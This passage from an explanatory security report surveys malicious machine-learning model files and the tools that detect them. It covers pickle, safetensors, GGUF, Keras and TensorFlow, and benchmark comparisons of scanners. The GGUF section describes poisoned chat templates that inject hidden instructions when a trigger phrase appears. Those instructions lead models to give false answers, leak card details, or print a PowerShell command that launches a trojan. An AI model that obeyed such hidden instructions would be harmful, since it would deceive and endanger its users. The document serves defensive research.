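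In Qin and colleagues' tests on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO missed no malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones on average. Because DITTO doesn't make the dangerous calls, it should be able to report a call to a Windows function even on a Linux machine. But Qin and colleagues built both the tool and the test collection, so the result needs checking on files someone else chose. DITTO also examines only pickle-based models, which leaves out loader scripts, and no static tool can read a command that a server hasn't sent yet.

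Digregorio and colleagues suggest that monitoring with their boundaries could also continue after the test, while the model is in real use with the victim's own packages, inputs and running time. RE-MOAT currently interrupts the program at every system call, so they would replace that method with a faster one. They haven't tested such a version.

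## Do formats other than pickle remove the problem?

Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, can't store instructions, so a loader has nothing in the file to execute. This removes the risk from the weights themselves, but other common formats store programs as well as weights.

### Safetensors: a header and numbers

A safetensors file starts with a number that gives the length of the header. The header follows, written in JSON, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. A file containing a single 2-by-2 array of 32-bit numbers is 96 bytes long:

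| Length | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bytes | The number 72 | Length of the header |
| 72 bytes | `{"layer1.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}` and three spaces | Name, type, shape and position of the array |
| 16 bytes | Four numbers of 4 bytes each | The weights |

The loader reads the header and checks it against the data. Four 4-byte numbers need 16 bytes, the header reserves bytes 0 to 16 for them, and the file ends there. The loader then exposes those bytes as an array. No field in the header names a function to call, so the format has no equivalent of pickle's `STACK_GLOBAL` or `REDUCE`. An attacker can choose any name for the array, but the loader uses it only as a label.

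Düzgün points out that the safetensors loader also rejects a file if its arrays don't fill it exactly. One extra byte makes loading fail, so a program can't be added after the weights. This check was once incomplete. Trail of Bits audited the library in 2023 for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI and found no flaw that let a file run code, but it found missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once. The developers fixed this.

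According to *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025), over 700,000 models on Hugging Face used safetensors in 2025. *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that many leading language models now use safetensors by default and that the main programs for running them support it. Some new models still use pickle. In an October 2026 paper, Qin and colleagues used Hugging Face's own scan results to identify 8,859 pickle-based models in recently created, popular repositories. The hub had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

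If a repository offers both formats, a user of the `transformers` library can avoid the pickle copy by passing `use_safetensors=True`.

### What safetensors leaves in place

Safetensors does not prevent attacks through loader code or the configuration entries that can run it. The fake Privacy Filter would have worked just as well with safetensors weights.

Bugs in the program that reads the file are a separate risk. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting* mentions that malformed safetensors files, such as ones with overlapping arrays, could still crash or overload a program. The consequences can be worse for GGUF, a format used by programs that run language models on personal computers. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes a flaw in llama.cpp, the best-known of these programs. A calculation in its GGUF reader could produce a number too large for its variable and wrap round to a small one,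 which made the program read or write outside the memory it had reserved. Attackers can sometimes use such an error to run their own code. The developers have fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 8.9 out of 10.

OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) covers a less serious flaw that lets a file stop the same program by triggering an internal check. Both flaws are ordinary software vulnerabilities that a company can deal with by updating llama.cpp, and neither means that GGUF stores code.

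The chat template is harder to deal with because it is part of nearly every language model and works as designed when an attacker abuses it.

### GGUF and the chat template

GGUF is attractive because a single file contains everything needed to run a language model. The file starts with a short header and a table of metadata, followed by a table of each array's name, shape and position, some padding, and the weights. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026. About 89.5% of the hub's quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that they fit on smaller machines, were in GGUF format.

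Companies that train models usually publish them at full precision, and volunteers make most of the quantised copies. GGUF users therefore often download a well-known model from an uploader they don't know.

One entry in the metadata is the chat template. A language model reads a single stretch of text, so the template turns a conversation into that text and marks who wrote each part. It is a small program in Jinja2, a template language that supports loops and conditions, and the software runs it before every reply. Models in safetensors and PyTorch formats have the same kind of template, but in a separate text file that is easier to inspect.

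A template can also add text that the user never sees. Fogel and colleagues describe a poisoned template this way, where *m* is the conversation and *T(m)* is the text that the original template would produce:

- If the user's latest message contains a chosen trigger phrase, the new template gives the model a hidden instruction followed by *T(m)*.
- Otherwise, it gives the model exactly *T(m)*.

The hidden instruction comes before any instructions from the company running the model, in the position that models learn to follow most readily. The attacker doesn't change the weights. In the test models, the attack added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

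A Python package for running GGUF models once executed their templates without restrictions, so a template could run code on the computer (CVE-2024-34359). The developers fixed this by sandboxing Jinja2, the template engine. The sandbox does not block hidden instructions in a template, because they are only text until the model acts on them.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered a doctor instead of a priest. Neither the trigger phrase with a clean template nor the poisoned template without the phrase changed accuracy much. In another test, the hidden instruction was to insert a web address chosen by the attacker.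 Models did so in 90% of answers when instructed to make the address visible, 81% when instructed to hide it in the page's code and 67% when instructed to encode it.

Switching to another program doesn't help. Three of the models behaved much the same in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, since all four run the template before the model receives any input.

A malicious template can do more harm when the model controls an agent, a program that can browse, edit files or run commands. Fogel and colleagues gave a browsing agent a shopping task and a template triggered by the words on a payment form. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B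 and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's rate was lower because it often ran out of tokens while reasoning or kept to the user's task, not because it refused the instruction.

These models are small, and the effect might be stronger or weaker in larger ones. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports a similar attack on models that classify text, so the effect probably doesn't depend on one team's set-up.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned GGUF files to Hugging Face. The completed security scan of one file they documented raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

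### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

The same method was found in real attacks in November 2026. Düzgün, who publishes security research as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates. Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts. All five were GGUF files advertised as "uncensored" or as having their refusals removed.

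An account called Mir2k published two of them, which had 1,946 downloads in total by 27 November. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last array of weights. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a PowerShell command. If the user copied and ran the command, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan from the end of the file and started it.

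The trojan, which its author named ollie, is an 11.47-megabyte program. Most of it is a copy of Tor, the anonymity software it uses to reach its operator. It steals saved browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, and can capture the screen and webcam. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It marks itself as critical to Windows, so ending the process crashes the machine.

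The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, which had 482 downloads. The copies contained no trojan, but if the user's message included the words "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

The attack would have worked only if the model followed the hidden instructions and the agent had permission to run commands, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*. It may often have failed, because the model had only 1.7 billion weights and even the larger Qwen3-8B followed hidden instructions in 19% of triggered AgentDojo cases.

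The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but that number comes from 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün explains that downloads aren't people. Loading the Mir2k files did nothing harmful by itself. To be infected, a victim also had to run the printed command. No one has published a count of infected computers.

### Why the usual checks missed them

A program such as llama.cpp reads only the parts of the file that the header and tables point to, so the model loads and answers as usual with an extra 11 megabytes at the end. The safetensors library would reject a file with data added this way.

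Antivirus software could in principle have recognised the Windows program in the first Mir2k model, which was not compressed. But the attacker had put about half a megabyte of filler after it, so a check that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second model, compression removed the program's recognisable signature. ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus engines nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

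File size is another likely reason. According to Hugging Face's documentation, as cited by Cornelißen, the hub only checks files under 2 gigabytes for malware. A user in the hub's forum thread *ClamAV - Scanning Files Larger than 2GB* describes the same limit in ClamAV. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion weights, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes at four bits each, a common setting.

A sandbox that loaded a Mir2k model and gave it a prompt would probably have recorded nothing unusual either. The model only produced text, and the harmful system calls would have come later, from PowerShell. To catch this, a defender has to check the model's output as well as its effects on the computer.

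The attacker also changed the files after publishing them:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people were expecting |
| 22 and 24 November | Mir2k uploads the two models, with the trojan but with clean templates |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both templates, then replaces them again about nine hours later |
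| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the report, with all five models still online |
| 28 November | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled all five |

A company that checked only the templates would have approved either model on 24 November. If its software always fetched the newest version, two days later it would have received the template with hidden instructions. Hugging Face's scan of the new commit probably wouldn't have helped, since Fogel and colleagues' experience suggests that its scanners weren't looking for such instructions.

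Pinning would have helped because the template is inside the GGUF file, so changing it changes the file's hash. Cornelißen recommends recording the commit and hash and distributing exactly that copy. A copy pinned on 24 November would still have contained the trojan, but not the text that prompted anyone to start it.

### Removal and confirmation

Cornelißen queried Hugging Face's API on 29 November and found all five repositories disabled. Faisal says they were disabled for breaching the content policy and cites a later count of 2,807 downloads. On 29 November, one copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's own model library, where the model's page showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen didn't download this copy but found that its published hash matched the one in Düzgün's report.

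This confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second site. Hugging Face disabled the repositories, which also supports the report. The account of what the trojan does still comes only from Düzgün, since the other articles summarise that analysis.

Five repositories is a minimum, because the scan looked only for poisoned templates and hidden data, and attackers may use other methods. Even so, five of 226,310 GGUF repositories is about one in 45,000, far below the rate that Ali and Case found.

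### Inspecting and rebuilding a GGUF file

Hidden data after the weights is easy to find, because the file specifies where the weights end. A checker adds the start of the data section to the end offset of the farthest array and compares the result with the file size. Suppose the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest array ends 5,000,000,000 bytes after that. The weights then end at byte 5,006,000,000. If the file is 5,018,000,000 bytes long, it contains 12 million bytes that no loader will read, far more than the few bytes of padding that are normal.

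Düzgün published a tool, gguf-radar, that makes this comparison and examines the template without running the model. It can check a model on Hugging Face without downloading the whole file, according to *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The tool can also rebuild a downloaded file by copying the weights unchanged into a new GGUF file, leaving out the surplus data and replacing a malicious template. Düzgün identified four places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden. The attackers used two of them, and the rebuild cleans all four.

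Rebuilding is attractive because nobody has to recognise the hidden program. But earlier research, beginning with *EvilModel* in 2021, showed that an attacker can store a program in the least significant bits of the weights with little effect on the model. A rebuild that leaves the weights unchanged would preserve that program, though the program would still need other code to extract and start it.

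Cornelißen hadn't tested the tool, which was two days old at the time of writing. Cornelißen advises reading its code first and running it in isolation.

Checking a template takes more judgement. The simplest method is to extract it and compare it line by line with the one from the company that made the model. Fogel and colleagues published a script for this. An added condition that reacts to the user's words stands out, but so do legitimate changes, such as a company's own instructions or safety rules. A defender can avoid the comparison by telling the program to use a reviewed template instead of the embedded one. In llama.cpp, the `--chat-template-file` option does this.

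Fogel and colleagues suggest that hubs search templates for a combination of features: a condition that tests the user's message for specific text, a system instruction that depends on that condition, and wording such as a command or a web address. This search would have flagged the poisoned files in their tests, but they acknowledge that an attacker could disguise the template. An allowlist might be practical, because they counted only 3,130 different templates across all the GGUF files on Hugging Face, few enough for people to review once. The hub could then mark any file whose template was new.

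### Keras and its safe mode

Keras files usually store the whole model. Most layers are entries in a configuration file that name a standard class and its settings, but a Lambda layer lets a developer add a custom Python function. Keras saves the function's compiled code in the file and restores it when someone loads the model. As JFrog explains in its account of CVE-2024-3660, an attacker could use this to run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the file.

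Keras responded with safe mode, which refuses to restore such functions. Oligo Security then found that safe mode covered only the newer `.keras` format. Keras still loaded files in the older H5 format without this protection, so an attacker could publish the model in that format instead. According to afteractionintel's *Hacking the AI*, Keras gave no warning that it was ignoring safe mode, and the gap later received its own identifier, CVE-2025-9905.

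Safe mode had a different weakness in the new format. A `.keras` file describes each part of the model by name, and the loader finds the matching class or function and creates the part from the settings in the file. In CVE-2025-1550, an attacker could edit the configuration so that the loader found and called something other than a model component. The attack needed no compiled code, so safe mode did not block it. This is essentially the same problem as pickle's, because data in the JSON configuration determines which function the loader calls.

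JFrog later found more ways to bypass safe mode using Keras's own internal functions. RE-MOAT, which monitors system calls, detected the Keras exploits in its tests, but scanners took longer to detect them. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face added rules from Protect AI for CVE-2025-1550 after its disclosure, while other scanners on the hub still missed examples weeks later. Scanners also flagged harmless models just for containing a Lambda layer.

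Some hubs have relied on these formats instead of scanning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found in 2025 that neither Keras Hub nor TensorFlow Hub systematically scanned the files it distributed. Because safe mode also had flaws, Keras Hub users had less protection than they may have assumed, and TensorFlow Hub had a similar problem.

### TensorFlow models as programs

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph, in which each node is an operation, such as multiplying two arrays, and each link passes one operation's result to another. The format contains no pickle and normally no Python code. But TensorFlow has operations for much more than arithmetic, and its security documentation warns that models are programs.

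Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My model is malware to you*, found 1,083 functions that TensorFlow 2.15.0 saves as part of a model. They used a language model to classify what each function could do, such as read files or send messages over a network. They then built four attacks from 20 of these functions. The attacks leaked a file, revealed the victim's network address, ran code and gave the attacker a command line. They tested the attacks against ModelScan and the scanners on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, and none of the attacks were detected.

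Nabeel and Starov (2025), in *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs*, used a language-model agent to do a similar search of version 2.18.0. They looked for operations that can read or write files, or send or receive data, despite having a different stated purpose, such as debugging. They describe one model that sends out a private file and another that plants a program to run later.

The sample code for these two models, as printed, would probably not work on a victim's machine. Both rely on passing data through a Python function in a way that, according to TensorFlow's documentation, leaves the function's code out of the saved model. The attacks in Zhu and colleagues' study are better evidence, and RE-MOAT reports running four samples from it.

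Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TF-301* describes a rule against TensorFlow operations that read or write files, and recommends avoiding SavedModel where possible. A scanner that applied this rule would also flag ordinary models. A SavedModel keeps its weights in separate files, and its graph normally includes the operations that save and restore them. A model that processes text may also read its vocabulary from a file. This is probably why ModelScan and ModelAudit couldn't tell malicious TensorFlow models from harmless ones in Ali and Case's tests.

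An operation's name is therefore too little information, but the graph also contains its arguments and links. Nabeel and Starov propose giving the graph to a language model and asking it to work in three steps. It identifies each operation that could read, write, send or receive, taking its arguments into account. It then looks at the order of those operations, and finally decides whether the combination is malicious and explains why. A simplified example shows how much the arguments matter:

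| Operation | Argument or input | Likely judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Read a text file | The vocabulary in the model's own folder | Normal |
| Read a text file | A private login key in the user's home folder | Suspicious |
| Send data to a server | The result of reading the login key | Theft |

The first two rows use the same operation, so a denylist would have to flag both or neither. The link in the last row is easier to follow than it would be in a Python script, because a graph records where each result goes. However, a model can assemble a file name or address while it runs, and a static check may then be unable to determine the argument. An unknown file or server should probably trigger manual review.

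Nabeel and Starov don't report how many malicious models their method catches or how many harmless ones it flags, so it remains a proposal. They recommend it as a second check after ordinary scanners and still advise running untrusted models in a sandbox. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* recommends combining an allowlist of operations with sandboxed loading. The allowlist would have to limit which files an operation may open, because otherwise a malicious model could use the operation that restores the weights to read a login key.

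A sandbox test of a SavedModel should include running a prediction, because the attack that Nabeel and Starov describe starts only when the program requests one. A defender who needs only the weights can avoid the graph. TensorFlow can read the weights directly from the SavedModel's separate weight files, and the defender can then load them into an architecture whose code comes from a trusted source.

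## How do the inspection methods compare on the same files?

Kellas and colleagues published the files they used to test PickleBall, and other teams have since run their own tools on them. The collection has 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 files labelled malicious. Ali and Case compare seven tools on it:

| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Malicious files missed (of 84) | F1 score |
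|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 51 | 0 | 76.7% |
| PickleScan 1.0.4 | Static scanner | 16 | 5 | 88.3% |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | Static scanner | 16 | 9 | 85.7% |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | Static scanner | 91 | 2 | 63.8% |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | Static scanner | 252 | 82 | 1.2% |
| DynaHug | Sandbox with a trained classifier | 252 | 0 | 40.0% |
| ModelShield | Sandbox with attack patterns | 0 | 37 | 71.8% |

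A file counts as flagged by PickleBall if the tool refused to load or run it. Most of ModelShield's 37 misses are payloads that couldn't run in its sandbox or did nothing harmful there.

One of the 84 malicious files has no payload, and all the static scanners passed it, so each has one extra miss in the table. ModelAudit missed only one actual payload, which called a function from a third-party package. Kellas and colleagues examined ModelScan's nine misses. Five files used functions that weren't on ModelScan's list, and three loaded a further payload at run time. In the last file, the payload came after the pickle's first STOP instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. Python stops there too, so that payload wouldn't run unless another program loaded the rest of the file.

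PickleScan has the highest F1 score, but F1 depends heavily on the share of files that are malicious, which is a quarter in this collection and about one in 2,600 among models on Hugging Face. Flagging every file, as DynaHug did here, gives an F1 of 40% on this collection but would give less than 0.1% on Hugging Face.

### Two definitions of malicious

Digregorio and colleagues tested six tools on nearly the same files. They found 253 harmless models in the published collection, one more than the paper reports. They removed three Windows payloads and relabelled the file without a payload as harmless, which left 254 harmless and 80 malicious files.

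They then scored every tool twice, once with the original labels and once with 21 more files counted as harmless, most of which only print a message.

| Tool | Harmless flagged, original labels (of 254) | Harmless flagged, new labels (of 275) | Malicious missed, original labels (of 80) | Malicious missed, new labels (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
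| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 96 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling 0.1.7 | 96 | 117 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan 0.8.7 | 16 | 35 | 7 | 5 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 1 | 38 | 17 |

The two scorings use the same tool verdicts and differ only in the labels. PickleBall, `weights_only` and Fickling blocked all 21 disputed files, so each has 21 more false positives under the new labels. ModelScan flagged 19 of the 21. RE-MOAT and ModelTracer passed all 21, which counts as 21 misses under the original labels and none under the new ones.

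The new definition suits a sandbox, and the people who chose it had built one. But they published both sets of results and didn't adjust RE-MOAT's list of permitted actions to improve either.

Most of the gap between ModelShield's 37 misses and RE-MOAT's zero comes from the labels. If the 25 files that Digregorio and colleagues removed or relabelled were all among ModelShield's misses, as their descriptions suggest, ModelShield would have missed about 12 of the remaining 59. Up to five of those 12 needed packages that its sandbox lacked, whereas Digregorio and colleagues had installed by hand every package the collection required. Another four only created a harmless file, which ModelShield's patterns allow. RE-MOAT still did better on these files, but only by a handful of cases.

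### Why the results for Fickling conflict

Fickling missed 82 of 84 malicious files in one study and none of 80 in the other. In the first study it also flagged every harmless file, so it classified only two of the 336 files correctly. Random guessing would have done far better, which suggests a problem with the test rather than with Fickling's rules.

Ali and Case write that Fickling couldn't parse PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions, but they don't say how they counted crashes. If they counted a crash as a miss for a malicious file and as a false alarm for a harmless one, a tool that could read almost none of the files would get about this score.

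Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. The same version of Fickling caught 33 of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, including all 19 plain pickles. When Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from the hub, together they flagged only 565. Most of the models in the survey were for PyTorch, so the total would probably have been far higher if Fickling flagged every harmless PyTorch file.

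Fickling also has more than one mode, according to the documentation in Trail of Bits' *fickling 0.1.11* (2026). Its allowlist mode hooks into Python's pickle module while a program loads the model, so PyTorch opens its own archive and Fickling doesn't have to. Another mode checks a pickle file for signs of malicious code, and users can run it from the command line without loading anything. The module that handles PyTorch's formats is an optional install.

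| Study | Version | Apparent mode | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digregorio and colleagues | 0.1.7 | Allowlist during loading | 80 of 80 | 96 of 254 |
| Ali and Case | 0.1.11 | Static check | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Ohayon and colleagues | Development copy | Static check | 88% | 43% |
| Nambiar and colleagues (other files) | 2025 copy | Static check | 2,025 of 2,025 | 2,025 of 2,025 |
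| Trail of Bits (other files) | 2025 release | Allowlist during loading | 100% | 1% |

The modes in the table are partly inferred. Digregorio and colleagues describe the loading hook and group Fickling with the other allowlist tools, but don't say which mode produced their scores. Ohayon and colleagues describe rule-based warnings from the decompiler. Their percentages don't work out to whole numbers of files in the full collection, so they probably excluded files that Fickling failed to read.

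In the test by Nambiar and colleagues, Fickling flagged every file. Their example of a false alarm is a harmless model that imports PyTorch's tensor class, which isn't part of Python's standard library. A check that flags this import will flag a great many PyTorch models.

The two results for the allowlist mode differ mostly because the tests used different files. Trail of Bits used popular Hugging Face models, which mostly need the same few imports. The PickleBall collection has many models that store custom classes, and `weights_only` rejected the same number of harmless models there as Fickling did.

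It may also matter when the program switches on the hook. The documentation for version 0.1.11 said to do this before loading a model. PyPI's *Fickling*, which covers version 0.1.13 from November 2026, says to do it before importing PyTorch, NumPy or any other library that uses pickle. Presumably a library imported earlier can keep using the original, unchecked functions.

### What the hub scans found

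Two teams have also run their sandboxes on large numbers of models from Hugging Face:

| | ModelShield | RE-MOAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the team scanned | 105,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 |
| What the sandbox monitored | Loading and one prediction | Loading only |
| Largest file | 5 GB | 16 GiB |
| Confirmed malicious | 41 | 23 |
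| Rate | About 1 in 2,600 | About 1 in 3,400 |

The rates are fairly close, considering that one study counted models and the other counted files. Neither is a good estimate of the number of attackers. In the list Ali and Case published, nine of the 41 models came from one account and 22 came from four accounts. Most of those have names that suggest scanner tests. One person uploading a batch of demonstrations can therefore change the rate noticeably.

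### Why 41 out of 41 isn't a detection rate

Ali and Case also tested the static scanners on the 41 models. ModelAudit caught 38, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. ModelShield is listed as catching all 41.

ModelShield's score was guaranteed, because the list includes only models that it detected. The list therefore can't measure ModelShield's recall, which is the share of all malicious models that it catches. The selection is also unfair to the other scanners, since it leaves out any model that they would have caught and ModelShield would have missed. Similarly, RE-MOAT's 23 files show that its alerts were correct, but not what it missed.

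The PickleBall collection has a similar bias in favour of earlier tools. Two existing detection systems had found 82 of its 84 malicious files, so it contains few of the kinds of payload that those systems miss. Nambiar and colleagues showed how much this can matter by making two malicious versions of a set of 1,000 harmless models. The first version contained known malicious payloads, and the second contained payloads that used functions from lesser-known Python packages. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught all 1,000 files in the first version but only 44 in the second.

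A better check of ModelShield uses files that other tools identified. The static scanners found eight malicious models among the 10,000, and ModelShield caught five of them, or 63%.

With only eight models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 90%. If 63% is roughly right, the 105,000 models contained about 66 malicious ones instead of 41. Even that estimate leaves out models that both the static scanners and ModelShield would miss.

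### What rarity does to false alarms

Only eight of the static scanners' 565 alerts on the 10,000 models were correct, a precision of 1.4%. Precision was low because only eight of the models were malicious. The scanners flagged just 5.6% of the 9,992 harmless models, but that produced 557 false alerts.

The same arithmetic works for the larger scan. PickleScan and ModelScan each flagged about 6% of the harmless PickleBall files. At that rate, 105,000 models would produce about 6,300 false alarms. The table shows how the result changes with the false-positive rate, assuming that 41 of the models are malicious and the tool catches every one:

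| Harmless models flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (ModelAudit on the PickleBall files) | 37,800 | 0.1% |
| 6% (PickleScan and ModelScan on the same files) | 6,300 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,050 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 80% |

Catching more of the 41 would barely change the last column, so for a hub, the false-positive rate largely determines whether people can follow up on the alerts.

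The 36% for ModelAudit is probably too high for ordinary models. The four static scanners, including ModelAudit, together flagged less than 6% of the 10,000 models from the hub. The PickleBall collection has an unusual number of models that store more than weights, and those are the ones scanners misclassify.

A tool that makes no errors in *n* attempts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n* (the usual 95% limit). ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files, so its false-positive rate could be up to 1.2%, which would mean over 1,200 false alarms in 105,000 models. Ali and Case report how many malicious models they confirmed on the hub, but not how many other alerts they dismissed. The evidence for RE-MOAT is stronger. It raised 23 alerts on 77,974 files and all 23 were correct, which puts the limit at about 0.004%, or four false alarms in 105,000.

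### What a scan costs

Ali and Case timed six of the tools, leaving out the time needed to download each model:

| Tool | Median (seconds) | Mean (seconds) | 90% of scans finished within (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 | 4.08 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 | 4.46 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 | 11.05 |
| DynaHug | 3.54 | 9.55 | 19.98 |
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 | 35.47 |

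Throughput depends on the mean time per model, because a few slow models take up much of the time. ModelShield's mean limits one copy to about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026, by Düzgün's count. One copy would need about 674 days to test one model from each, and 23 copies would need about a month. Ali and Case ran each copy on a virtual machine with four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, so 23 copies would be a modest amount of hardware for a large hub.

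The actual time needed would be longer. A 5 GB file takes 40 seconds to download at one gigabit per second, which is longer than most of the tests take. Many repositories also hold several model files, some files exceed ModelShield's size limit, and publishers keep uploading new versions.

Static scanners need less computing time, but people have to check their alerts. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, the 557 false alarms from the 10,000 models would take about 93 hours to check. ModelShield would need about 49 hours of computing time to test the same models. A hub could save much of the reviewers' time by sending only the flagged models to a sandbox, but it would then miss any malicious models that the static scanners had passed.

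RE-MOAT's times aren't directly comparable, because Digregorio and colleagues measured only the time it adds to normal loading or inference. On a laptop, set-up added 0.1 to 2.3 seconds and monitoring added up to about 3.2 seconds. Monitoring takes longer when loading large models, because reading a bigger file takes more system calls.

Ohayon and colleagues give a misleading time for PickleBall. They list an average of 14,000.42 milliseconds per file, compared with less than one millisecond for their own classifier. That number is exactly the sum of two medians from the PickleBall paper: 14.0 seconds to generate a policy and 0.42 milliseconds to enforce it. A user generates the policy only once for each version of a library, so the time per file is much closer to 0.42 milliseconds.

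### Who did the measuring

Most of these scores come from developers of one of the tools being compared, and their own tool usually does best on the measure they emphasise. This can happen without any dishonesty, because developers know which settings and packages their own tool needs and tend to run the others in their default setup. They also choose the test files and decide what counts as malicious.

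DynaHug's F1 score fell from 0.9963 in its developers' tests to 0.40 when Ali and Case ran it on a wider range of models. ModelAudit shows a similar gap. Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit* reports no false positives on a final run of 100 models, but ModelAudit wrongly flagged 91 of the 252 harmless PickleBall files. Promptfoo had already removed false alarms over several rounds on real Hugging Face models. The two tests may also have used different copies of the program, because Ali and Case cite a copy published by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

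Two teams with no stake in PickleScan both found that it passed 236 of the harmless files in the PickleBall collection, which makes the result more convincing. Ohayon and colleagues used version 0.0.30 and counted 255 harmless files, while Ali and Case used version 1.0.4 and counted 252.

The papers agree less on ModelScan's results. Three report that it flagged 16 harmless files in this collection, but Ohayon and colleagues report that it flagged every harmless file. They counted a file as malicious if ModelScan's "Total Issues" field was anything other than zero. They don't explain this result, which may come from how their script read the output.
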